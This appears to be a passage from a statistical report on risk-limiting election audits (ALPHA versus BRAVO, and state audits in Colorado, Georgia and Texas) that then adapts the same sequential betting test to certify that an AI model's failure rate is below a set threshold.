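The update can also be written as a wager:

T_j = T_(j−1) × [1 + λ_j × (X_j − μ_j)], with λ_j = (η_j/μ_j − 1)/(u − μ_j)

Lambda (λ_j) sets the size of the bet. In a two-candidate contest with an estimate of 55%, lambda is 0.2. Each vote is 0.5 away from μ_j, so the stake is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, the same as for BRAVO's gambler. Lambda is 0 when η_j equals μ_j, so there is no bet, and 1/μ_j when η_j equals u, which stakes everything.

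Staking everything gives the highest *expected* wealth after the next ballot if the winner really won. With a 60% winner, it multiplies the expected wealth by 1.2 with each ballot. But the first vote for the loser permanently reduces the wealth to zero. A gambler who plays for a long time should instead maximize the money's average growth rate, a rule that John Kelly published in 1956. For a two-candidate contest, that means setting η_j to the true share. Nobody knows the true share during an audit, so ALPHA uses the best available estimate.

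To guard against the same ruin, the audit program rlauxe lets users cap how much of the wealth can be lost on a single ballot, according to its February 2026 documentation, *Risk and betting functions*. For a comparison audit with a one-point margin and no errors, a 90% cap raises the sample only from 596 ballots to 662.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues had already built audits from wagers of this form. Each choice of lambda corresponds to a choice of eta, and vice versa, so ALPHA's tests and theirs belong to the same family and differ only in how they pick the bet. One of their strategies, a priori Kelly, fixes the bet from the reported totals, much as BRAVO does. Another, SqKelly, ignores the totals and divides the starting money among many gamblers, each with a fixed bet size. It gives more to those who bet small, because small bets suit close contests. The combined bet is still fair if the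 election was tied. The gamblers whose bets suit the true vote share soon hold most of the money.

After each ballot, the auditors also express the evidence as a lower bound, which is the lowest average that the sample has not yet ruled out. This bound stays below the true average throughout the audit with probability at least 1 − alpha, and the auditors confirm the winner once it passes 1/2.

Auditors can carry wealth from one pile of ballots to another, as a gambler carries money from one bet to the next. This helps in states such as California, where counties have to draw their samples independently. Suppose ten counties each end with a wealth of 2, which is weak evidence in any one of them. Multiplying these gives a combined wealth of 1,024. Fisher's method, an older way of pooling evidence, would give a p-value of 0.84, which is almost no evidence. A wrong outcome could come from many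 different patterns of votes across the counties, so the auditors have to test every pattern in which the reported winner didn't win, and the combined wealth has to reach 1/alpha for each.

### ALPHA against BRAVO

Stark ran ALPHA in the same simulations as BRAVO, with a 5% risk limit, 1,000 audits for each true share, ballots returned to the pile and a cap of 10 million draws. These are some of the average sample sizes:

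| True share | Reported share | ALPHA, d = 10 | ALPHA, d = 100 | ALPHA, d = 1,000 | BRAVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 45 | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| 60% | 60% | 187 | 160 | 151 | 149 |
| 55% | 55% | 822 | 702 | 608 | 598 |
| 52% | 52% | 5,584 | 4,882 | 4,127 | 3,590 |
| 50.5% | 50.5% | 102,500 | 91,024 | 79,414 | 58,266 |
| 54% | 55% | 1,337 | 1,162 | 1,009 | 1,048 |
| 60% | 50.5% | 195 | 235 | 426 | 1,529 |
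| 60% | 70% | 195 | 197 | 326 | Over 10 million in some runs |
| 52% | 60% | 5,797 | 6,020 | 15,609 | Over 10 million in some runs |

When the reported share is exactly right, BRAVO should need fewer ballots than ALPHA, as Wald's proof implies. Its advantage is tiny for comfortable margins if d is large, but bigger in close contests. With a true share of 50.5%, ALPHA needs 36% more ballots than BRAVO with d = 1,000 and 76% more with d = 10. An error of one percentage point in the reported share can remove the advantage, as the row for a true share of 54% shows.

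ALPHA improves most on BRAVO when the machines overstate the winner's share. Stark reports samples up to five orders of magnitude smaller than BRAVO's, but that figure comes from comparing ALPHA's average with BRAVO's worst runs. When the true share was 60% and the reported share was 70%, ALPHA examined about 200 ballots on average, while at least one BRAVO audit examined more than 10 million.

Most BRAVO audits in that example do finish. Rivest's *ClipAudit* (2017) seems to be wrong in stating that BRAVO would go to a full recount "with high probability" in this case. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (Huang, Rivest and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same mismatch in a contest with 20,000 ballots, and BRAVO confirmed the winner within 2,000 ballots in 83% of the audits. Applying Ville's inequality to a power of T shows that at least 8% of such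 audits would never reach a wealth of 20. With a cap of 10 million draws, that 8% alone raises BRAVO's average above 800,000 ballots, or about 4,000 times ALPHA's.

In a real election, the number of ballots cast limits how many an inefficient test can examine. Stark also simulated 100,000 audits per setting on contests with 20,000 ballots, this time sampling without replacement. With a true share of 55% and a reported share of 70%, BRAVO's test needed 14,260 ballots on average and ALPHA with d = 10 needed 874. That 16-fold reduction could decide whether a county has to count nearly every ballot. It depends on a sensible choice of d, though, since ALPHA needed 4,692 ballots with d = 1,000.

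SqKelly, which does not use the reported share, needed 587 ballots in the same contest. It was often the best method when the reported share was wrong, so an audit that spreads its bets can do well without learning from its sample.

### When many ballots are blank

ALPHA does less well if most of the ballots have no vote for either candidate, as can happen with a minor office. Suppose three-quarters of the ballots are blank in this sense and the rest split 55–45. The average over all the ballots is then 0.5125, so ALPHA's estimate settles there and it stakes about 2.5% of its wealth on each ballot. The best stake is 10%, because blank ballots barely change the wealth and the ballots that do change it split 55–45.

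In Stark's simulations of this case with 100,000 ballots, ALPHA checked an average of 5,603 ballots when it started from 55% with d = 1,000, more than twice the average for SqKelly (2,329) or a priori Kelly (2,297). Starting ALPHA from an exaggerated 70% cut its average to 3,147 because it kept the bets larger for longer.

ALPHA still did best overall across 60 combinations of true share, number of ballots and proportion of blanks. Its best settings were d = 100 and a starting share of 60%, regardless of the share the machines had reported. With those settings, it needed a geometric average of 1.54 times as many ballots as the best method for each combination, compared with 1.89 times for SqKelly.

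Blank ballots also matter for the choice between ALPHA and MINERVA, the audit designed for checking ballots in rounds. Stark objects that MINERVA requires officials to know in advance how many votes for the two candidates each round will contain, and they can't know that when some of the ballots they draw will be blank or for another candidate. In 2022, Stark considered it an open question whether any round-by-round method could handle such ballots and still require checking fewer ballots than ALPHA.

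## What do the laws require, and what happened when states ran these audits?

Sixteen US states, home to 49% of eligible voters, conducted RLAs as of July 2026, according to the Movement Advancement Project, which maps state election laws. MIT Election Lab counts only seven states that require the audits, so most of the others presumably leave them optional or are still running pilots. Texas made RLAs mandatory for statewide contests from September 2026. Its secretary of state counted 16 other states with similar audits, in a release that The Gilmer Mirror printed as *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026).

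State laws differ in ways that affect how much an audit can guarantee. Verified Voting, an election-security group, describes three of these laws in *Colorado Audit Laws*, *Georgia Audit Laws* and *Texas Audit Laws*.

| | Colorado | Georgia | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | Secretary of state sets it, now 3% | Statute caps it at 6% in 2026 and 5% from 2028 | No figure in the statute |
| Contests | At least one statewide, and at least one other in each county | The top of the ballot, the main federal and state offices, and one lesser state office | One or more statewide, which the secretary of state picks |
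| What officials draw | Single ballots, to compare with the machine's records | Whole batches, to compare with the machine's totals | Single ballots, to read without the machine's records |
| Deadline | Before results are final | Before certification | Any date the secretary of state sets |
| Power to change the result | Yes, if the audit leads to a recount | Unclear | Not specified |

### What the statutes leave open

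Colorado's rules come closest to the textbook definition, since the audit continues until it meets the risk limit or ends in a full hand count. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 1-7-515*, requires an audit that limits "to acceptable levels" the risk of certifying an outcome that a full recount would contradict, but it doesn't give a number for that limit.

Texas law is much looser. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to auditable voting systems*, passed in 2021, requires the secretary of state to use "widely accepted statistical methods" to decide how many paper records to count, but it sets no maximum risk. If the sample is unconvincing, the paper records replace the electronic ones as the official record of the vote, but the act doesn't require anyone to count them all. Radcliffe reports that officials may order a full hand recount if necessary. If they can also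 choose not to, the audit has no guaranteed risk limit. The flow chart in the Texas Secretary of State's *Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2026) has counties sample more ballots whenever the risk is still too high, so this training material is closer to a true RLA than the statute is.

The 2021 act required counties to finish the audit at least 24 hours before the canvass, the step that makes results official. An amendment described in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) removed that deadline and lets the secretary of state set the date. If an audit runs past certification, it could reveal that the wrong candidate won when the result is harder to correct. Even an early audit may not lead to a correction, because most post-election audits in the United States have no mechanism for changing an outcome, according to Lovato's *Risk Limiting Audits Practical Application*.

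The choice of contest matters as much as the deadline. In 2022, Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, audited his own re-election, which he had won by 9.3 percentage points, the largest margin of any statewide race. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2022) reported that he declined to audit the much closer US Senate race. That race was going to a runoff anyway, which gave him some excuse for skipping it. Still, an official who picks the contest after seeing the results can choose the one least likely to cause trouble, and the risk limit covers only that contest.

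Georgia's legislature removed most of that discretion in a 2026 special session. The new law requires officials to audit the contests for certain offices whenever they are on the ballot, including governor, US senator and US representative. Five state leaders, including the minority leaders of both legislative chambers, vote to choose one more contest from a list of lesser offices.

California has kept RLAs voluntary. Its default is still the 1% hand count, according to Verified Voting's *Audit Law Database*. Assembly Bill 2125, passed in 2018, let counties run an RLA instead, starting with the March 2020 primary. A voluntary scheme lets counties learn the method at their own pace, but it works poorly for statewide contests because the sample has to be drawn from all counties' ballots.

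### Colorado's routine

Colorado passed its law in 2009. Regular audits began eight years later, in November 2017, according to *The Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit Project (CORLA) and related work*. Neal McBurnett, a software developer, had run early audits in Boulder County in 2010 with his own code and later worked on the statewide software, as he recalls in *Colorado's Risk-Limiting Tabulation Audits* (2023).

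By the Friday after an election, Colorado's secretary of state names the "target contests" whose outcomes the audit must confirm. The random draw takes place at a public meeting 13 days after the election, and county audit boards must report by the day before the canvass deadline. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2023), the target contest with the smallest diluted margin determines how many ballot cards a county must check. The diluted margin is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballot cards, including those with no vote in the contest.

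In the early years, some counties ran ballot-polling audits because their machines couldn't export a record of each ballot. Every participating county now compares individual ballots with their records. The state started with a 9% risk limit for comparison audits and cut it to 3% as counties became more comfortable with the work, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA) FAQs*. If the machines made no errors, the stricter limit requires only about 46% more ballots, because the sample grows with the logarithm of 1/alpha, where alpha is the risk limit. For a contest with a two-point lead, the sample grows from roughly 250 ballots to 360.

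The audit boards read every contest on each sampled card, but the risk limit applies only to the target contests. One county, which counts its ballots by hand, is exempt from the audit. Since 2023, counties that use instant-runoff voting have had to develop their own audits for those contests. If an RLA cannot go ahead, a county has been required since 2024 to use an older kind of audit that checks at least 5% of its voting devices.

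Secretary of State Jena Griswold announced on 19 November that Colorado's audit of the November 2026 election had found no discrepancies, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). Under the state's timetable, the random draw would have taken place only three days earlier.

### Georgia counts five million ballots

Georgia's audit of the November 2020 presidential election was the hardest test so far in a close race. The machine count put Joe Biden ahead of Donald Trump by 0.3%. A lead that small required a full manual count of just over five million ballots, according to *Risk-Limiting Audit Report Georgia Presidential Contest, November 2020* (2020) by VotingWorks, the nonprofit that assisted the state. Between 11 and 19 November, audit boards in all 159 counties sorted and counted 41,881 batches by hand.

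Under BRAVO's formula, a ballot-polling audit needs about 670,000 ballots on average when the lead is 0.3% and the risk limit is 5%. Officials would spend almost 14,000 hours finding and reading them at the 75 seconds per ballot estimated from Rhode Island's pilot. Sorting whole boxes into piles is much quicker per ballot, so counting every ballot was probably easier than sampling. With equipment that keeps a record of each ballot, a comparison audit could have confirmed the same lead with about 2,000 ballots, provided it found no discrepancies.

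VotingWorks (2020) reported that the hand count changed the margin by 496 votes, less than 0.01% of the 5,023,513 votes counted. Biden's 0.3% lead was about 15,000 votes, so the change was around 3% of his lead and he remained the winner.

Georgia was the third state to conduct a legally binding RLA, according to VotingWorks. But the hand-counted totals did not replace the reported ones, and Verified Voting considers it unclear whether Georgia's audits can bind the official result. Both counts had the same winner, so nobody had to determine what the law requires when they disagree.

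### From single ballots to whole batches

Georgia's 2019 and 2020 pilots sampled individual ballots. In 2022 the state instead sampled whole batches, counted each one by hand and compared the count with the machine's total. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia’s 2022 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Results* (2022) quotes VotingWorks calling the 2022 audit the first official statewide audit of this kind in the country.

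The state has repeated the exercise several times since:

- In the 2024 presidential contest, 381 of 442 batches matched exactly, and officials considered the differences in the other 61 to be within the expected error, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024).
- In a November 2025 election for the commission that regulates utilities, 351 of 355 batches matched, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger* (2025).
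- The May 2026 primary was the first time that Georgia audited two contests at once. The audit confirmed both outcomes, the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) reported.
- In the June 2026 runoff, counties counted 401 batches and agreed with the machines on more than 99.99% of the votes, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

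The audit of the November 2026 midterms was far bigger. It had a 5% risk limit and covered 20 contests, made up of six statewide races and all 14 of Georgia's US House seats. Counties hand counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots. Many ballots counted towards more than one audited contest, so there were 1,539,171 checks, each of one ballot in one contest. The hand counts matched the machines in 99.98% of these checks, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026), which relays figures from the audit report. The audit ran from 12 to 18 November. Raffensperger certified the results that Friday, according to the Statesboro Herald's *It’s official* (2026).

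A match of 99.98% leaves about 300 differences. Even if each had shifted a lead by two votes, errors at that rate would change a margin by only about 0.04 percentage points. That is reassuring for a contest with a lead of several points, but much less so for one decided by a few hundred votes. To measure the risk, auditors have to compare the differences with each contest's margin.

### Why batches take so many ballots

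A million ballots is a very large sample for a method whose main advantage is small samples. The sample is so large because a few bad batches can contain enough errors to change the winner, and a smaller sample could miss them.

Suppose a contest has 1,000 batches of 1,750 ballots each, which is about the average size in Georgia's 2026 sample. The machines report 55% to 45% in every batch, but the contest was actually a tie. To create that lead, the machines must have switched at least 5% of the ballots from the loser to the winner. If an auditor compares randomly drawn individual ballots with the machines' records of them, each draw therefore has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding an error, and 59 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

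If the auditor can compare only batch totals, the errors may all be in about 91 batches in which every voter actually chose the loser, with the other 909 batches accurate. Each draw then has about a 9% chance of hitting a bad batch, so it takes about 32 draws to have a 95% chance of finding one. That is fewer draws than before, but 32 batches contain 56,000 ballots.

An audit needs almost as many draws with large batches as with small ones, so a state that halved the size of its batches would roughly halve the number of ballots it had to count.

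Batch audits need the machines to report only a total for each batch, so they work with equipment that keeps no usable record of each ballot. Workers can also count a whole container without searching it for one particular sheet. But a state choosing new equipment should probably care a lot about records of individual ballots, since they can reduce the sample from tens of thousands of ballots to dozens.

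### Texas starts with an easy case

Texas's 2021 act allowed five years to prepare for statewide audits. It required a pilot programme from November 2022 in at least five counties, including one with a population of at least 500,000. After each pilot election, the secretary of state had to report to legislators and recommend whether to delay the statewide launch. The state also planned practice audits in several counties for the November 2025 election and the 2026 primary, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Post-Election Hand Count Audits and Risk Limiting Audits* (2025).

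Those training slides contain BRAVO's full rule, so county officials were learning the 2012 design, without ALPHA's updating bets or the rules for rounds in MINERVA and PROVIDENCE.

BRAVO is good enough for the first mandatory audit, which covers James Talarico's reported 12-point win over Ken Paxton in the US Senate race. That lead is about 1.19 million votes, so nearly 10 million people voted. With a lead that large and a 5% risk limit, BRAVO needs to check about 420 ballots on average.

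Texas made the draw on 18 November and scheduled the checking for the next two days. Radcliffe's article appeared while counties were still reviewing ballots, before there was a result. The 2021 act requires the secretary of state to publish the result online within three days after the audit is completed.

At 75 seconds each, 420 ballots take about nine hours of work statewide. Texas has 254 counties, so the average county would handle fewer than two ballots, and many small ones would probably handle none. Yet every county has to take part, including the few that count all their ballots by hand, and each must train its staff, keep its ballots in order and make an inventory of them. Most of the effort therefore goes into preparation, which takes about as much work whether the contest is close or not.

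Equipment is another expense, because the act requires voting machines to produce a paper record that the voter can read. For some recently bought systems, it offered to reimburse the full cost of conversion if local authorities finished by November 2022, and half if they finished by November 2026.

The state still requires its older audit once the RLA is complete. Counties that use electronic voting equipment must hand count ballots from at least 1% of their polling places or from three polling places, whichever is more, with similar minimums for early and postal votes.

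### Errors by the people who count

Nearly all the differences Georgia found were small. In 2022, only eight of 328 batches were off by more than two ballots. State officials attributed most of the differences to hand-counting mistakes, and they are probably right, because people counting hundreds of ballots lose their place or let two sheets stick together.

The explanation is also convenient for the officials who bought the machines. Auditors in an RLA must treat the hand count as correct, so they cannot dismiss a difference merely because they suspect the people counting made a mistake. They can recount the batch, but if the difference remains, they must treat it as evidence against the reported result.

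The share of batches that matched exactly rose from 86% in 2024 to 99% in 2025. Counties may have become better at counting. But turnout for a special election is usually much lower than for a presidential one, so the batches were probably smaller and gave people fewer chances to make mistakes.

A comparison audit also needs proof that nobody altered the machine totals to match the paper after the draw. In 2024, Georgia posted a hash, a short code computed from its file of batch totals. Anyone could later check the published file against the hash, which would no longer match if the file had changed, as the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024) explains. This is a good safeguard, but the hash appeared on 15 November, apparently a day after the hand counts started. It protects the audit fully only if it is public before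 anyone knows which batches the draw has selected.

### Most contests get no audit

Georgia's May 2026 primary included at least 1,785 contests, and the RLA covered two of them. The counting failures in DeKalb County and Monmouth County both affected local races, which Georgia still does not require counties to audit. County officials in Georgia may audit additional contests. Colorado does better because it selects at least one additional contest for each county, but most local races there also have no risk limit.

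Auditing every local contest this way would be expensive. Small contests are often close, and when only a few thousand ballots were cast, the sample has to include a large share of them. A town council race with 2,000 votes and a lead of 20 votes may need a full hand count.

Georgia has tried to fill the gap with software. After the May primary, it audited the scanned images of all 2,081,900 ballot cards, found 159 discrepancies and confirmed the outcomes of all 1,785 contests, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026). A second reading of the images could catch a mistake like DeKalb's, where the scanners had the wrong list of candidates, but not false or missing images, because the audit doesn't check the paper ballots. The two methods work well together because the RLA checks the paper for a few important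 contests and the image audit covers the rest less rigorously.

### Do the audits persuade anyone?

Officials usually present RLAs as a way to build public confidence. When Georgia launched its 2026 audits, Raffensperger stood by the accuracy of the results and quoted Ronald Reagan's "trust but verify", according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). He didn't think the audits were needed, but he wanted the public to be sure. That framing doesn't suit a procedure that presumes the reported outcome is wrong until the ballots show otherwise.

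Little research has examined whether the audits have the intended effect. *Election Auditing* (Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues, 2023) concludes that much work remains to be done.

Some critics reject sampling altogether. After Texas announced its audit, the former CBS correspondent Lara Logan called it "worse than useless" and urged Republicans who had won their races to demand a check of all the paper ballots. The podcaster Joe Oltmann, who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" and also wanted a hand count of the entire race.

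The statistical reply is that a full count adds very little when the lead is wide. Someone who finds a 5% risk limit too lax can ask for a lower one. In the Talarico race, cutting it to 0.1% would raise BRAVO's expected sample from about 420 ballots to about 960, out of nearly 10 million. When the sample doesn't provide strong enough evidence for the reported outcome, a proper RLA goes on to the full hand count that the critics want.

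That reply convinces only people who accept the statistics, and Georgia's experience suggests that a full hand count wouldn't satisfy everyone else. The state counted every presidential ballot by hand in 2020 and found the same winner, yet Focal News still described election integrity as a flashpoint there six years later. Hand counting also introduces mistakes, as Georgia's batch audits show.

Counting ballots can't settle some of the critics' other demands. Logan wanted an investigation into whether the people who voted were eligible, but neither an RLA nor a full hand count could determine that, because a ballot doesn't show who cast it. Oltmann's call to publish every chain-of-custody record is more reasonable, since an audit provides little assurance if someone could have tampered with the ballots first.

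States also differ on who can watch the audits. Georgia requires counties to audit in public view and to release the details within 48 hours. Colorado also lets the public watch. The 2021 Texas act lets candidates appoint watchers but gives ordinary voters no right to attend.

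## How does the audit become a test that a model's failure rate is below a limit?

An election audit tests whether an average is above one half, and a test of a model's failure rate replaces one half with a different threshold. If the failure rate must be below 1%, the model has to pass more than 99% of cases, like a candidate who needs more than 99% of the vote. The running wealth and the stopping rule stay the same.

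### From votes to scores

The evaluator scores each randomly drawn case 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, so the null hypothesis becomes an average score of at most 1 − p0. The evaluator also needs a guess at the model's true failure rate, written q here, which has to be below p0. Putting 1 − p0 and 1 − q into ALPHA's update rule in place of μ and η gives two multipliers:

- for a pass, multiply T by (1 − q)/(1 − p0)
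- for a failure, multiply T by q/p0

As in an election audit, the average multiplier is 1 for a model at the threshold and below 1 for a worse one, so the chance that T ever reaches 1/alpha and produces a false pass is at most alpha. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems against a threshold that a public authority sets before testing starts, so nobody can pick a limit that the model happens to meet.

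Each case has to be drawn independently. Running one prompt ten times does not give ten independent cases, because a model that gets a prompt wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) shows that the standard sequential certificate can pass a model too easily when its answers are correlated across runs of the same prompt, and corrects this by using the prompt as the unit of sampling.

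Scores between 0 and 1 work too, since ALPHA's proof needs only bounded numbers. An evaluator could give 1 to a harmless output, 0 to the worst kind and 0.5 to something in between. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a method for evaluating language models one test question at a time, allows graded scores. But with graded scores the certificate covers average severity, which can hide how often severe failures occur. A model that produces a half-bad output in 1.6% of cases gets the same average as one that produces the worst possible output in 0.8% of cases. Separate limits for minor and severe failures are usually better.

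### A worked example

With a threshold of 1%, a risk limit of 5% and a q of 0.5%, each pass multiplies the wealth by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each failure halves it. A failure has a much larger effect because a model at the threshold fails twice as often as the one the evaluator is betting on, though both pass nearly every case.

In logarithms, a pass adds 0.00504 and a failure takes away 0.693. The target of 20 has a logarithm of 3.00, so a run without failures reaches it at the 595th case. Each failure then costs about 138 further passes:

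| Failures | Case at which the model passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 595 |
| 1 | 734 |
| 2 | 872 |
| 5 | 1,288 |
| 10 | 1,981 |

As long as q stays fixed, the timing of the failures doesn't matter. If a model fails twice in its first ten cases, its wealth drops to 0.26, but it will still pass at case 872 if it doesn't fail again.

For a model that really fails 0.5% of the time, the average gain per case is

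0.995 × 0.00504 − 0.005 × 0.693 ≈ 0.00155

so the audit takes about 1,900 cases on average. The spread is wide. Just over half of these audits finish within 1,600 cases, 84% within 3,000 and 96% within 5,000. Betting on half the threshold is a reasonable default when nobody knows the true rate, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans its tests of AI systems around the same assumption.

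Before the wealth reaches its target, it also measures how strong the evidence is so far. Kaur (2026) makes an equivalent calculation for safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. At these rates, 458 clean prompts favour the lower failure rate by ten to one, and 915 favour it by a hundred to one. A run of 520 prompts with one harmful output still favours it by almost seven to one. Lowering the risk limit from 5% to 1% therefore raises the number of clean cases needed from 595 to 915, an increase of 54%. Making the failure-rate threshold five times stricter would require about five times as many cases.

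### Models close to the limit

This audit will probably never certify a model that fails 0.8% of the time, even though that model meets the 1% limit. Bets on a 0.5% failure rate increase the wealth in the long run only if the true rate is below about 0.72%, so at 0.8% the wealth tends to shrink and has about a 40% chance of ever reaching 20. BRAVO has the same problem when the machines overstate the winner's share.

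The table shows the average number of cases for a 1% threshold and a 5% risk limit. The last column is for a hypothetical evaluator who knows the true rate and bets on it.

| True failure rate | Bets on 0.5% | Bets on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 595 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 690 | 445 |
| 0.2% | 820 | 620 |
| 0.5% | 1,940 | 1,940 |
| 0.8% | 60% never pass | 13,800 |
| 0.9% | 86% never pass | 57,300 |

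Bets that adapt to the data, as in ALPHA, can let the model with a 0.8% failure rate pass. They still need at least 13,800 cases on average, because even an evaluator who already knew the true rate would need that many. That is about seven times as many as for a model at 0.5%.

Adapting is also harder here than in an election. Nearly every ballot in a two-candidate race gives information about the winner's share, but a good model may go hundreds of cases without failing, and the estimate then falls towards zero. Suppose the evaluator starts with an estimate of 0.5% and gives it the weight of 100 cases. After 400 cases without a failure, the estimate is 0.1%, and a failure on the next case reduces the wealth by 90%. With a weight of 1,000 cases, the estimate would be 0.36% and the same failure would reduce the wealth by 64%. When failures are rare, the starting estimate should probably have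 a large weight.

Any valid sequential test needs many cases when the margin between a model's failure rate and the limit is small. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) proves that the expected number of cases must grow at least in proportion to one over the squared margin for any sequential test with a fixed error limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for testing that stops once the chance of meeting a *new kind* of failure is below a limit. For any valid procedure, some systems that already meet the limit will take arbitrarily long to test. A developer who wants a quick certificate therefore needs a model whose failure rate is comfortably below the limit.

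### The fewest cases that can ever be enough

The best possible result is a sample with no failures at all. The calculation that gave 299 clean cases for a 1% threshold works for any p0: the probability of n clean cases at the threshold, (1 − p0)^n, has to be 5% or less. That gives a minimum for any method with a 5% risk limit:

| Threshold p0 | Fewest cases, all of them passes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
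| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The minimum is close to 3/p0, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

To pass a model after the minimum number of cases, the evaluator has to set q to zero, so a single failure permanently reduces the wealth to zero. With a 1% threshold, a model that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. Even a model that fails 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the limit, has about a one-in-four chance of not passing.

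The evaluator can hedge by giving half of the starting money to a gambler who bets on a perfect model and half to one who bets on a failure rate of 0.5%. A run with no failures then passes after 352 cases, instead of the 595 needed if all the money is bet on 0.5%. If a failure ruins the first gambler, the second has to multiply their starting money by 40 instead of 20, which takes as many additional cases as making up for one extra failure.

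A poor choice of method can waste far more than this. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose bound that is valid every time the results are checked but doesn't account for how little the scores vary when nearly all are passes. With a 5% error limit, its formula would need roughly 32,000 cases without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

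Existing safety benchmarks are generally large enough to test whether a model's failure rate is below 1%, but not much lower limits. Kaur looked at eight benchmarks with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 items needed for a 1% limit, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. If a model has no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 174 such prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time.

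### Why sampling cannot certify very rare failures

For a chatbot with ten million requests a day, even a certified failure rate of just under 0.01% allows almost 1,000 failures a day. That may be fine for rude answers, but it is not fine for help with a biological weapon, where one failure could matter more than all the others together.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the same problem in testing software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, which takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. This modest target was acceptable because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system with no software.

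Aircraft software has much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years. They also considered fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. For six experimental programs, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

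AI developers have one advantage over them. By running many copies of a model, developers can test it faster than users could send requests. Butler and Finelli accept that this would help for a system with few inputs and quick tests. But somebody or something also has to judge the outputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one failure in a billion requires about three billion clean runs. At a minute per run, a person would need about 25,000 years of full-time work to judge them all.

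The same paper offers a way to reduce the number of test runs. If a mathematical proof covers most of a program's inputs, testers need to sample only from the rest. Suppose the unproved inputs make up a millionth of all use. The failure rate on those inputs then only has to be below 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 clean runs to show instead of three billion. Nobody can prove much about the behaviour of a large language model, but a developer can sometimes prove something about the software around it, such as that an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete one, whatever the model outputs.

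Backup defences help for a similar reason. Two safeguards that each miss 1 case in 1,000 will together miss one in a million if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli reject this assumption of independence for programs that separate teams write to the same specification, because no feasible experiment could confirm it at such low failure rates. An AI model and an AI monitor with similar training may well miss the same cases.

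Testers can also try to provoke the failure instead of waiting for it. In Kaur's illustration, a team of skilled attackers would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000, one unsuccessful attempt by this team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark. To use the calculation, evaluators have to measure the team's success rate on models they already know to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports this rate. The result measures how easily an attacker can provoke a failure, not how often users will see one.

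Li and colleagues point out that if a failure can do unlimited harm, no sampling method can limit the expected harm by certifying that the failure is rare, because an event too rare to appear in any sample could still account for most of the total. The failure-rate test is therefore most useful for failures that are fairly common and individually tolerable.

### Closed logs and open streams

The election method carries over most fully when the population is a fixed list, such as last month's logged answers or the questions in a benchmark. The evaluator can then grade every item, which is equivalent to a full hand count.

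Drawing each output only once also reduces the number that must be checked. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the log has 200 outputs. If the null hypothesis is true, the log contains at least 10 failures, so each clean output drawn raises the share of failures among those that remain. An audit that finds no failures therefore passes after 51 outputs, instead of the 59 needed if outputs could be drawn more than once. For a log of 1,000 outputs and a 1% threshold, the minimum falls from 299 to about 258. The saving is negligible in a log of millions, as it is in a large electorate. The audit of the 200 outputs can also end at the tenth failure, which proves that the log's failure rate is not below 5%.

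Most people who ask for a certificate care about future use, though, and future requests keep arriving, so there is no full count to fall back on. Bad luck or a small margin may therefore keep a good model from getting a certificate.

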